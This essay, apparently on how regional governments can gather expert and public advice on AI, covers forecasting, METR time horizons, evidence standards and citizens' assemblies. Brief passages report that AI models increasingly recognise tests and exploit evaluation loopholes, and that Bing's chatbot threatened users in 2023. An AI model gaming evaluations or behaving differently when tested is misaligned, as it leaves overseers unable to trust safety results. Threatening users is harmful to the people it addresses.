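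Public health researchers grade evidence with a system called GRADE, which normally starts randomised trials at high certainty and observational studies at low certainty, then adjusts the ratings for strengths and flaws. The Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani points out in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) that AI policy has no routine as mature as this. A panel can still borrow the idea, but it should also ask whether a good result applies to local residents. In one test that Bengio and colleagues describe, AI models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States and 12% of those about Ethiopia.

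Once the panel has graded its evidence, it has to say how sure it is. In 1951 American intelligence analysts called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. The IPCC avoids this ambiguity by tying its words to numbers, so that "likely" means a chance of at least 66%. Advisers should also say what a number is based on, because a 10% chance based on hundreds of similar cases deserves more trust than one that three people agreed on informally.

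An entry in the panel's advice on the tutor might read:

> We think there is a 60% chance that the tutor will raise mathematics scores in its first year. Our confidence in this estimate is low because the supplier paid for the only trial and has since replaced the model. One of our three members puts the chance at 35% because many pupils here would use the tutor in their second language. We would advise against buying it if fewer than half the pupils in a ten-school pilot were still using it after eight weeks. We will revise this advice in four months, or sooner if the supplier changes the model again.

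The minister now knows why the panel's members disagree and can pay for a pilot that would help settle the matter. The panel said in advance what a bad result would be, so it will find one hard to explain away.

### When the developer ran the test

For frontier models, the developer's figures are often the only ones available. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on research tasks of two to four hours between March and October 2026. The company warned that part of the gain may come from changes in which tasks its researchers delegate. Suppose agents succeed at 60% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones. If researchers delegate equal numbers of each, the success rate is 35%. If they learn what agents are good at and delegate 80% easy tasks, it rises to 50% with no improvement in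 the model. Averages also hide large differences between kinds of work. OpenAI put the agents' success rate at 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves a model to users.

Outside evaluators help, but they depend on the developer for access. When Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, METR kept the right to say so. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) has a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, and warns that much of the hidden material had several plausible interpretations. A regional panel that agrees to look at confidential results should insist on publishing a table like that. METR has a tie of its own to declare, since it gets free computing credits from the major AI companies, though its money comes mainly from philanthropies, according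 to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*

Bengio and colleagues found that AI models were increasingly distinguishing tests from real use and exploiting loopholes in evaluations. A bad result in a safety test shows that a model can misbehave, but a good result is weaker evidence that it is safe, because the model may have recognised the test.

Few regional governments could afford to produce better evidence about frontier models. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that just measuring how long fifty 32-hour tasks take humans, with two skilled people attempting each task, would need 3,200 hours of work and could easily cost more than a million dollars. But a region can run a test that the developer will not have run, by giving a model a few hundred old requests from the region's benefits office and comparing the answers with what staff decided.

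### How the International AI Safety Report handles doubt

The International AI Safety Report has to do the tutor panel's job on a larger scale. World leaders asked for it at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit. Yoshua Bengio, who also co-chairs the UN panel, chairs the report and has ultimate responsibility for its text. For the 2026 edition, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl led a writing team of more than 30 people, and over 100 experts contributed.

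More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of an advisory panel. The UK government's list of them, published in July 2025 under the title *International AI Safety Report*, includes Canada's chief science adviser, a Sony executive nominated by Japan and a lawyer from the US Department of Commerce. The United States is not among the countries named in the finished report. Panel members gave only technical feedback. AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, also reviewed the draft. The writers decided which comments to accept, so no government could hold up a sentence the way governments can at the IPCC.

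The writers are not allowed to recommend specific policies, so the sections describe gaps in the evidence and the difficulties that policymakers face. Bengio keeps to this rule in public. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) he says that AI is advancing faster than efforts to manage its risks, which puts "the ball in the hands of the policymakers". He then argued that countries have a rational interest in an international agreement, but he was speaking as a researcher and not as chair. The rule makes sense for a report backed by so many governments, because they would not agree on what to do. A regional panel advises only one government, so it can go further and set out options.

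The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, has four scenarios for AI progress up to 2030: it might stall, slow down, continue at its recent pace, or accelerate until AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive work. Bengio and colleagues use these scenarios, call all four plausible, and say there is little consensus on which is most likely. That is honest, but a finance minister cannot budget for them without some idea of how likely each one is.

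Forecasts are more useful on whether AI will speed up its own development, because they show how far apart different groups are and what would narrow the gap. In a pilot study, forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two. Specialists in AI forecasting gave a median of 20%. Superforecasters, who have no special knowledge of AI but an excellent record of prediction, gave 8%. They raised their estimate to 18% when they assumed that AI systems had begun to outperform human researchers on projects lasting a month.

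The 2026 edition concentrates on risks at the frontier of AI and leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, which the first edition covered in 2025. A regional government that buys software for its schools and courts needs advice on those subjects and will have to find it elsewhere.

A yearly report proved too slow, even with interim updates in October and November 2025, the second on safeguards. The February 2026 edition projected that by 2027 AI could complete programming tasks of several hours with an 80% success rate. Ramez Naam's essay *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* includes a chart, based on METR's data, that puts one of Anthropic's models at four hours at the same success rate in early 2026.

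### What a delay costs

The projection failed because it assumed that time horizons would go on doubling every seven months. Kinniment and colleagues, in METR's update of November 2026, put the doubling time at 3.6 months, a little shorter than the four months of METR's earlier chart. If a study takes *t* months, the time horizon at the end of it is

2^(*t* / 3.6)

times what it was at the start. The right-hand column below uses the doubling time of 196 days for 2019 to 2025 from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

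| Length of the study | Growth at a doubling time of 3.6 months | Growth at a doubling time of 196 days |
|---|---|---|
| 59 days | 1.5 times | 1.2 times |
| Nine months | 5.7 times | 2.6 times |
| One year | 10 times | 3.6 times |

If a panel finishes in 59 days, the models it describes are not much weaker than those on sale when it reports. The table assumes the panel's evidence was up to date on its first day, which is generous.

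It also assumes a steady rate. Early in 2026, *METR time horizons now 10x/year* predicted that growth would probably slow down in 2026 or 2027. A doubling time of 3.6 months is still tenfold growth a year, so growth had not slowed by November. It may still slow, in which case the middle column would overstate the downside of a long study.

A single measurement is much less certain than the trend. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's range for one model ran from 5 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 13 times the bottom, a bigger gap than a year of growth would produce. *Against the METR graph* (Witkin) objects that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people on unrealistic programming tasks. METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, which answers part of this criticism.

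The most serious doubt is whether the trend applies outside tests. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Naam used the companies' internal records to estimate the longest real research task that AI can complete 80% of the time. His estimates were about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, while the tests imply many hours. He also found that OpenAI's figure had grown much more slowly since June than forecast. These estimates depend on how researchers choose and describe their tasks, but they are based on actual work.

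Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no scale of AI ability has equal steps like those on a thermometer. This objection would hold even if the tests were perfect. A model with ten times the time horizon is not ten times as useful or dangerous, and the difference between one hour and ten may matter more to a school than that between ten and a hundred.

A panel can therefore use this arithmetic to estimate how fast its description of AI will go out of date and to choose when to revise it. If it can accept a doubling of the time horizon between revisions, it should revise the description every 3.6 months, and if it can accept a fourfold increase, every 7.2 months. Advice that doesn't depend on what models can do, such as advice on who should answer for a wrong decision on benefits, can go much longer without revision.

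### How much evidence before a rule

Researchers have argued since 2024 about how much evidence governments should have before they regulate AI. That year Bommasani and 16 colleagues wrote that policymakers should have strong evidence of the risks before adopting "highly committal" rules, meaning ones that are expensive or hard to undo.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that a high standard can prevent the evidence from ever appearing. Companies decide what to disclose. After its Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Researchers also study what is easy to measure, and nobody can have data on an accident that has not happened. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it was destroyed on the tenth. Tobacco and oil companies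 used demands for more proof to delay regulation for decades, and Casper and colleagues complain that the 2024 article did not disclose that five of its 17 authors had ties to industry.

Their solution is to separate rules about what companies may do with AI, which they call substantive, from rules about how companies do it, which they call process rules. Banning a food ingredient is a substantive rule, while requiring ingredients to be listed on the packet is a process rule. They argue that ignorance can be a reason to postpone a ban but is a reason to introduce the label sooner, because the label produces information. They list 15 measures that would produce evidence about AI, including a register of frontier models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. In February 2025 the European Union had nine of the 15 fully in place. The United States and the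 United Kingdom each had one, a government institute for testing AI.

Companies may object that the paperwork is a burden and that the information collected will later be used to justify restrictions. Casper and colleagues answer that the large developers had already promised to do much of this work. Restrictions would follow only if legislators found the information convincing, which is how evidence should be used. This seems right for large developers. A small firm that sells a scheduling tool to one hospital would feel the burden more, so a region should keep its forms short.

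The two sides have since moved closer. In "Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy" (*Science*, 2025), Bommasani and a larger group argued that policy should also speed up the production of evidence. Both sides can therefore support a register or a duty to report incidents. They still disagree about restrictions, because one side wants strong evidence first and the other fears it will come too late.

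Researchers produce plenty of evidence about AI, and the International AI Safety Report summarises it, but Bommasani thinks nobody brings AI scientists together to agree on what it shows. He proposes that NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference that drew more than 16,000 people in 2024, do this through a working group that meets year-round, a section of the conference for papers that reconcile conflicting results, and debates with surveys of the participants. The first questions could be which tests of AI models are trustworthy and which companies a law should cover.

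An agreed list of trustworthy tests would greatly help a province that cannot afford to design its own. But the conference gets much of its funding from the AI industry. Bommasani thinks it can manage this problem the way it manages reviewers' conflicts of interest. He also acknowledges the criticism that the IPCC sometimes played down extreme outcomes when it looked for statements everyone could accept. Scientists would do better to seek consensus on methods and state their disagreements about probabilities openly, because those disagreements can affect a decision.

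### When to act early

Suppose a province is considering whether to spend €1.2 million on a team that would test AI systems before its schools and hospitals buy them. Officials worry that AI research will speed up so much that suppliers replace their products every few weeks. They estimate that hasty purchases would then cost the province €20 million. The province could avoid half of that loss by hiring testers once the speed-up was obvious, but it can avoid the rest only by starting now, because a good team takes two years to build.

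Call the cost of the measure *C*, the probability of the speed-up *p*, the loss *L*, and the share of the loss that only early action averts *s*. Acting early is worthwhile when

*C* < *p* × *L* × *s*.

Here *L* × *s* is €10 million, so the province should pay for the team if *p* is above 12%. The forecasters in the pilot study gave estimates on both sides of that threshold. At the specialists' 20%, acting now saves an expected €2 million, so the team is worth its cost. At the superforecasters' 8%, it saves an expected €0.8 million, so the province should wait.

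The minister is better off knowing both estimates, and what observation would raise the lower one, than knowing only their average. The average, 14%, narrowly favours the team, but it hides the fact that the decision depends on whom she believes. If AI starts to outperform human researchers on month-long projects, the superforecasters' estimate rises to 18%, acting now would save €1.8 million, and the disagreement no longer affects the decision. The province can write that condition into its budget today.

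The evidence has already shifted somewhat. Six years of progress in two is a threefold speed-up. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports that METR estimated a twofold speed-up at Anthropic, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. That estimate covers only one company, but a province that relied on the 8% forecast should ask the forecasters again.

The share *s* matters as much as the probability. If the province could hire a fully trained team overnight, *s* would be zero and the province should wait, however likely the speed-up was. If it only asked its suppliers to register their AI systems and report faults, at a cost of €100,000, and this averted the same loss, the threshold would fall to 1% and both groups of forecasters would be in favour. The strongest argument for Casper and colleagues' process rules is that an inexpensive measure that is easy to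 reverse needs much less evidence than an expensive one.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists then both at Princeton, argue in *AI Snake Oil* (2024) that probabilities for risks from human-level AI are meaningless because there are no past cases to calibrate them against. They are right that nobody should trust such a figure to the nearest percentage point. But a province that accepts the other estimates and refuses to pay for the team is implicitly treating the chance as below 12%. The minister only needs to judge whether the chance is above or below 12%, and to have a reason she can defend.

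### How well experts forecast

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting predictions from 284 experts on politics and economics. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) he reported that on average they did little better than chance and worse than simple extrapolation from past trends. Those who explained everything with one big idea did worst, though they sounded confident on television. Tetlock later ran forecasting tournaments for American intelligence agencies and found that some people, known as superforecasters, were consistently accurate. They broke questions into parts, looked for similar past cases and changed their estimates often, usually by small amounts. Even so, forecasts tend to become much less accurate a few years ahead.

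Researchers usually grade forecasts with the Brier score. For a single event, it is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Always answering 50% scores 0.25, so a forecaster whose average is higher than that would have done better by giving that answer every time. A government can track its own advisers' scores in a spreadsheet.

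The best long-running test of forecasts about AI comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit co-founded by Tetlock. In 2022 it brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts to predict the course of AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. By the middle of 2025, 38 of the shorter-term questions had answers. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups had done about equally well overall, though both had underestimated progress in AI. A panel therefore has no good reason to pick one group and ignore the other. A good score on events in 2024 also doesn't prove that someone is right about the risk of extinction by 2100.

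The Forecasting Research Institute now questions a standing panel every month. Its paper *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a round on how AI will affect AI research and the companies that do it. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panel members returned for the first time to a question they had answered in the summer of 2025, and also predicted METR's time horizon. Repeating a question shows who changes their mind and when. The panel is too new to have a record on events several years away, but its forecasts of METR's time horizon can soon be scored.

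Individual forecasts of AI in 2026 have been both too low and too high. Before METR's investigation of Anthropic, the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up the work by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 that year, and thezvi notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Thezvi reckons that the speed-up at Anthropic is several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025. But Naam reckons that the same scenario overestimated the length of real tasks that AI can complete by a factor of more than 100. A scenario can underestimate progress in one part of AI and greatly overestimate it in another, so a panel should score each prediction separately.

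A hasty revision can also mislead. In early 2026 a forecaster guessed that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, and probably between 15 and 40. A month later a new model reached about 12 hours, and the forecaster published *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. By November the best public models had reached up to 27 hours on METR's new tasks, well inside the original range. The comparison is rough because the tasks had changed, but it is possible only because the forecaster had published a range.

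### Using AI to prepare the advice

AI can help with the delays it creates. A panel with six weeks to report can have a model search thousands of studies, translate those in other languages and draft a summary in a day. But the model may invent references, a problem that sank a national policy in South Africa.

One way to reduce it is to limit what the model may draw on. *Building Understandable Messaging for Policy and Evidence Review (BUMPER) with AI* (2024), by a group that included Gates Foundation researchers, proposes that scientists build a tool on their own data and documents, with explicit checks on its answers. Officials can then ask about the evidence in ordinary language, and the scientists remain answerable for that evidence. This suits a settled subject such as measles vaccination better than frontier AI, where the collection may lack last month's most important paper.

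Models are also becoming useful forecasters. From January to April 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus had 173 AI programs compete with professional forecasters, with 297 scored questions in all. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that the professionals still won by a small margin. *AI forecasting in 2026* concludes that AI programs now beat the public but not the best people. It also reports that among the winning programs, those that avoided extreme probabilities tended to do better, a habit human advisers could copy. These contests mostly concern events a few months away. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* makes the same point about another contest, where only a fraction of the questions have been settled and most of those are short-term. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells forecasts by human superforecasters, but anyone can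 check how many questions remain open.

A panel could reasonably ask several models for a probability and treat the answers as one more opinion. It should be more cautious about letting them weigh the evidence. Models did worse than people when METR had them grade philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. Bengio and colleagues also warn of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output without enough scrutiny. A fluent draft makes this worse. A panel assessing a company's AI tutor should not use that company's model to summarise the evidence. Even a rival's model may repeat the same errors if both were trained on the same websites.

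Spot checks can miss most of the errors in an AI-drafted report. Suppose a report contains 200 factual claims and 18 of them are wrong. A panel member who checks 30 at random has about a one in twenty chance of finding no errors, and otherwise will probably find only two or three. A person therefore has to open the source behind every claim on which a recommendation depends, and even a panel with a six-week deadline has time to do this.

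## Bringing citizens into the decision

An expert panel can check every source behind its advice and still not know how much risk residents would accept. In 2019 the UK's data protection regulator worked with the Alan Turing Institute and health researchers in Manchester to put a question of this kind to two citizens' juries, each a group of 18 residents who heard evidence for several days. The jurors had to choose between a more accurate AI system that could not explain its decisions and a less accurate one that could. For diagnosing strokes and matching donated kidneys to patients, most preferred accuracy. For screening job applicants and deciding which offenders should get rehabilitation instead of prosecution, they valued explanations at least as much as accuracy. Engineers can measure how much accuracy is lost when a system has to explain its decisions, but not whether the explanation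 is worth that loss. The regulator drew on the juries' answers in guidance it published in 2020.

Residents also know who would bear a risk and what local conditions are like. A government should ask them about both before it writes the advisers' mandate, or it may find out too late that the advisers have studied the wrong question. After the experts have summarised the evidence, and while ministers can still change their plans, it should ask residents how much risk is acceptable. Residents who hear of a plan only when it is finished can still object to it, but they have little chance of improving it.

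### Asilomar

In the 1970s biologists learned to join genes from different species and copy them in bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA, and they had to decide whom to consult about it. Some feared that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, asked colleagues worldwide to postpone the riskiest experiments. In February 1975 about 150 molecular biologists met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to agree on how to resume them.

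*Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) reports that Berg drew up the final invitation list himself. Sixteen journalists could attend if they published nothing until the meeting ended. The scientists sorted experiments by likely hazard and matched the precautions to it. These included physical precautions, such as sealed laboratories, and biological ones, such as bacteria too weak to survive outside. On the last day only four or five people voted against the organisers' statement. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American biomedical research, based its safety guidelines of June 1976 largely on the scientists' work.

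They finished in three and a half days partly because the organisers kept biological weapons and the genetic modification of people off the agenda. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* treats the weapons threat as one of the most significant and least studied aspects of the meeting. In the 1960s, scientists, philosophers and theologians had argued about whether anyone should redesign human beings. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* describes how the debate narrowed in the 1970s to the hazards of laboratory experiments and the benefits of the new technology.

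Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, sent the participants an open letter saying that such decisions "must not be made without public participation". Fredrickson notes that the participants never formally discussed the letter. Their rules were cautious, and few other professions have stopped their own work before anyone was hurt. But the people who lived next to the laboratories had no say in the rules, and some soon demanded one.

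### The Cambridge review board

In 1976 Harvard University was planning a recombinant DNA laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with P3 physical containment, the second-highest of four levels. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, had fought Harvard for years over parking and new buildings. He learned of the plan from a local newspaper and called public hearings. According to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, the city council voted 5–4 on 7 July for a three-month moratorium on experiments at the two highest levels. The council later extended the ban.

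The council also asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to set up a review board. In a letter to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976), he explained that if he appointed supporters and opponents of the research, each side would try to win over the neutral members, and if he appointed scientists, he would struggle to find any who had not already made up their minds. He therefore picked nine residents, none of whom did biological research. Cramer lists them in *Sullivan Names Nine Residents To Sit On DNA Review Panel*: the city's health commissioner, a doctor specialising in infectious diseases, a public health nurse, a nun who worked for a hospital, a structural engineer, a businessman who had been mayor, a former councillor, a member of a neighbourhood committee, and Sheldon Krimsky, who taught at Tufts University.

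Sullivan asked them whether experiments at P3 might harm public health in the city. They could hire consultants, see laboratory plans and request reports from the safety committees of Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They were supposed to finish in two months but took more than four, meeting twice a week. Spotts, in *Science, Technology, and the Public*, reports that they spent 75 hours in hearings and 25 hours in discussion, besides the reading. By the end the board had eight members, who unanimously agreed that the research should continue under stricter rules than the NIH's.

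On 7 February 1977 the council voted 9–0 to make those rules law. Vellucci, who had demanded a "100 per cent guarantee" of safety, voted for them too. Under the City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977), every institution had to follow the NIH guidelines and several extra conditions:

- It had to write a safety manual and train everyone who worked in the laboratory.
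- Its safety committee had to include technicians and at least one resident with no ties to the institution.
- Experiments at P3 had to use a weakened strain of bacteria that rarely survives outside a laboratory.
- It had to test the altered organisms for resistance to common antibiotics, and try to detect whether any were surviving in its workers' intestines.
- It had to investigate unusual illnesses among those workers and report them to the city.

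Breaking the rules could cost $200 a day, and the health commissioner could close the laboratory. The city banned any experiment that needed more containment than this, and set up a permanent committee to review proposals and inspect laboratories.

The board's work is good evidence that people without scientific training can judge a technical dispute if they have enough time and can question both sides. Dalton reports in *DNA, Eventually* that George Wald, a Nobel laureate who opposed the research, and Matthew Meselson, a biochemist who supported it, both praised the board. Meselson's one reservation was about the rule on weakened bacteria, which he thought would have been strict enough for experiments at the highest level, P4. Daniel Hayes, the former mayor who by then chaired the board, replied that the rule added safety with little trouble for researchers. The members had taken it from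 a University of Michigan study and decided that the extra caution was worth the trouble.

The case is weaker evidence about ordinary residents, because Sullivan chose the board's members himself and several had held public positions. One member, Krimsky, had links to Science for the People and so was hardly neutral, though he signed the same conclusions as the others. The board also declined to discuss what it called the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering, which lay outside its mandate. Asilomar's organisers had excluded these wider questions too.

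Cambridge had no power over national science policy, but it could regulate laboratories on public health grounds such as sanitation and infection. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) shows that the city's rules applied to anyone who worked there, including private companies, whereas the NIH could impose its guidelines only on researchers it funded. In the mid-1980s, in a case about toxic chemicals, the highest court in Massachusetts confirmed that towns could set stricter health rules than the federal government.

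The rules hindered some scientists, including David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate at MIT, who complained that the city had banned experiments the NIH allowed. But they did not drive the biotechnology industry away in the long run. When Biogen looked for an American site in 1980, its managers preferred Cambridge to neighbouring cities because the political battle there was over. Another company, Genetics Institute, gave up on a building in Somerville after 200 residents turned out to question it. The universities were probably a bigger attraction than the rules. About 130 biotechnology companies now hold permits in Cambridge, and nobody has linked the research to a public health crisis, according to Cambridge Day.

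Biogen's arrival also produced the best example of local knowledge. The review board met again to consider the company's plans and found that wooden sewer pipes more than a century old ran under the area and leaked into people's basements. A national committee would have had no reason to ask about the pipes. Biogen then agreed to sterilise its waste before pouring it away.

Local rules need maintenance, however. In 1978 the council accidentally repealed the ordinance while passing another, and the mistake came to light only when Biogen wrote to the city two years later. By then the permanent committee had lost so many members that it could barely function.

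A region can't copy Cambridge's approach exactly, because closing a laboratory stops the experiments in it, but a frontier model usually runs on computers far away. The region can still make its AI contracts as specific as Cambridge's ordinance was.

### Consensus conferences and citizens' assemblies

Denmark developed a more systematic method in the 1980s. The Danish Board of Technology, which parliament had set up to study new technologies, held its first consensus conference in 1987, on genetic engineering in industry and agriculture. In a consensus conference, about 15 residents spend two weekends reading about the subject and writing the questions they want answered. They also help choose the experts who will answer them. They then question the experts at a public meeting of three or four days, attended by journalists and politicians, and withdraw to write a report they can all accept.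 The experts may correct factual mistakes in the report but may not change its conclusions. After the first conference, parliament decided not to fund genetic engineering of animals under its new biotechnology programme.

The organisers at first found participants through newspaper advertisements, which tend to attract people who already care about the subject. A citizens' assembly is larger and chooses its participants by lottery. One of the clearest recent examples, also regional, was held in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025 by the AI centre of the technical university EPFL and researchers at the University of Geneva. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes it.

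The organisers wrote to 7,000 people whom the Swiss statistics office had picked at random. Of these, 734 filled in a questionnaire about AI and 177 said they could attend for four days. The organisers drew 40 of the 177 by a weighted lottery, which raised or lowered each person's chances so that the group would resemble the region in age, sex, education and political views.

The members spent the first day learning how AI works and questioning two national MPs. On the second day they heard more experts and listed the issues that worried them, and on the third they cut the list to five. On the last day small groups drafted proposals, which the whole assembly debated and amended, voting where members disagreed. They asked for a federal AI office, an independent body to audit AI, a label for work made by humans, and a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. They also wanted more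 money for sports clubs, theatres and scouts, so that people would keep meeting in person.

The weakest part of the assembly's design was its follow-up. No government had commissioned it, so none had to respond to its 20 proposals. The organisers promised to publicise the proposals and look for ways to bring them into later debates. A minister who commissions an assembly can promise in advance to reply to each recommendation by a fixed date.

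A Belgian citizens' panel on AI had official backing but came too late to change the text of the EU's AI Act. In early 2024, while Belgium chaired meetings of EU ministers, 60 residents chosen by lot spent three weekends discussing AI and gave the government nine messages for the EU's future plans. Negotiators had already agreed on the Act's text in December 2023, though the residents could still comment on how the EU should apply it.

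The cost of an assembly depends mainly on its size and length. France spent more than €5 million on a climate convention that brought together 150 people for seven three-day sessions in 2019 and 2020. At the same cost per person per day, an assembly the size of the Swiss one would cost about a quarter of a million euros.

### Polls and deliberation

Most governments rely on polls instead, which are cheaper and reach more people. After the US elections of November 2026, the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who wants AI development to slow down, cited figures showing that four in five Americans, and almost 80% of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. He also reported that 67% of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% think it is advancing too slowly. In the Swiss questionnaire, 70% wanted public authorities to regulate AI strictly and 12%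 did not.

A legislator can conclude from these figures that rules on AI are popular, but not which rules people want or how much they would give up for them. Many respondents may never have thought about the question. When the Swiss respondents were asked who should be mainly responsible for governing AI, 27% did not know, almost as many as the 31% who chose the Swiss government.

A poll estimates what a whole population thinks now, while a deliberation explores what a small group thinks after learning about the subject and hearing objections, so neither can replace the other. If an assembly of 40 votes 24 to 16 for a ban, 60% of its members support it, but support in the population could easily be anywhere from 45% to 75%, even if the members were a perfectly random sample. With a random sample of 734, the margin would be about four percentage points either way. The members' reasons matter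 more than the count, because a minister can check whether those reasons would apply to other residents.

The Swiss results show how far the two methods can differ. Questionnaire respondents could choose up to two priorities for AI policy, and only 9% of their choices went to preventing unemployment and supporting workers. The assembly made work one of its five issues and proposed the tax. Part of the difference may come from the format, since five issues leave more room than two. Uncontrolled or dangerous AI received 21% of the questionnaire choices, but none of the assembly's 20 proposals dealt with it directly, although their introduction called for limits on AI's power to make decisions alone. A government that had consulted only the assembly might have concluded that residents cared little about losing control of AI.

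### Who takes part and who steers

Only 177 of the 7,000 people invited in Switzerland, about one in 40, were willing and able to attend. Compared with everyone who answered the questionnaire, they were more likely to have a degree (49% against 44%) and less likely to place themselves on the political right (7% against 11%). The weighted lottery cut the share with degrees to 38% and raised the share on the right to 8%.

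A lottery can correct only for the characteristics its organisers measure and include. The Swiss organisers balanced the group by age and politics but not by opinion of AI, although they had asked about it. People who give up two weekends to discuss AI are probably more interested in it than people who ignore the invitation. Organisers can reduce this bias by balancing the group by attitudes to AI as well, paying people for their time and providing childcare. Legislators also choose to stand for office, so even an imperfect lottery may bring in residents whom politicians seldom hear from.

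The suspicion that organisers steer the result is harder to dismiss. Marcel Salathé of EPFL's AI centre, one of the assembly's organisers, gave the main introduction to AI on the first day and spoke again on the second. By the end, members viewed AI more favourably on average, and they asked for lasting public funding for AI research, naming EPFL first among their examples. In the exit survey they rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, but they could not easily have noticed if information had been left out. None of this proves that anyone steered them. The Swiss already trusted universities far more than technology companies, by 57% to 10%, so the members might well have wanted to fund university research anyway.

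An assembly on AI should therefore not get its basic briefing from an institution that would gain from the recommendations. The Danish practice of letting residents help choose the experts is a good safeguard. Another is to have a small oversight group, with both critics and supporters of the technology, approve the briefing before assembly members see it. A government with enough money could also run two assemblies with different organisers and see which conclusions both reach.

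### Speed

A citizens' assembly seems slow compared with the development of frontier AI. The Swiss assembly met for four days, but its report came out in February 2026, three months after the first session, and the invitations went out well before that session.

But residents' values change much more slowly than AI does. The jurors of 2019 considered systems that are now obsolete, yet their view that a rejected job applicant deserves an explanation does not depend on how the software works. Assemblies should therefore concentrate on questions about values and leave experts to describe what the latest models can do.

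Politicians often cause more delay than the residents do. An Irish parliamentary committee recommended a citizens' assembly on AI in its first interim report (Irish Legal News, *Call for citizens’ assembly on AI policy and ethics*) and had to recommend one again in its second, in June 2026 (Fine Gael, *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). A permanent assembly, which the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* proposes for the United Kingdom, would avoid the argument over whether to hold one and could meet within weeks of an accident. Its members would need to be replaced regularly so that they don't gradually become another group of insiders.

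### Which recommendations governments adopt

Governments tend to pick the findings they like. In "Cherry-picking participation" (2018), Joan Font and colleagues followed 571 proposals from public participation in Spanish municipalities. Authorities were less likely to carry out proposals that cost more or challenged existing policy, and more likely to carry out those with strong local support. Some of this selection is reasonable, since a council has a budget and participants may not have seen all of it, but a council learns nothing from its residents if it adopts only what it already planned to do.

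The OECD's *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions* (2020) reports more encouraging results. Of the 55 deliberative processes for which it had data on implementation, authorities had carried out more than half of the recommendations in 42 and none in six. However, these 55 came from almost 300 cases, and governments are more likely to keep records of recommendations they carried out. Counting recommendations also gives minor ones, such as a new leaflet, the same weight as major ones, such as a new tax.

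The share of proposals from France's climate convention that the government adopted depends on who is counting. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass the proposals on "without filter", and in June 2020 he accepted 146 of the 149. Ministers then weakened many of them. In 2021 the environmental news site Reporterre judged that the government had adopted only about 10% as written, while the government's own count was much higher. The convention's members gave the government 3.3 out of 10 for how it had treated their work.

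The German-speaking Community of Belgium, a region of about 80,000 people, has made this kind of selection more visible through a permanent citizens' council, which it has had since 2019. The council's 24 members choose the subjects, and separate assemblies drawn by lot discuss them. The regional parliament must then debate each assembly's recommendations with that assembly's members and give reasons for any it rejects.

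## Routes by which expert advice reaches a regional government

A regional parliament that must give reasons for rejecting a recommendation needs someone who can explain the science behind it, but few have such a person on staff. Advice can reach these parliaments by several other routes, which differ greatly in price and speed.

### What differs below the national level

Many regional legislators work part-time. New Hampshire pays each of the 400 members of its House of Representatives $100 a year, so they need other income, and few have their own staff. The Texas legislature holds a regular session of 140 days every two years. If a panel reports to it in July 2027, just after the session ends, members cannot pass a law based on the report until January 2029 unless the governor calls a special session. By then the panel's description of AI would be badly out of date. Advisers to a legislature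 like this should check its calendar first.

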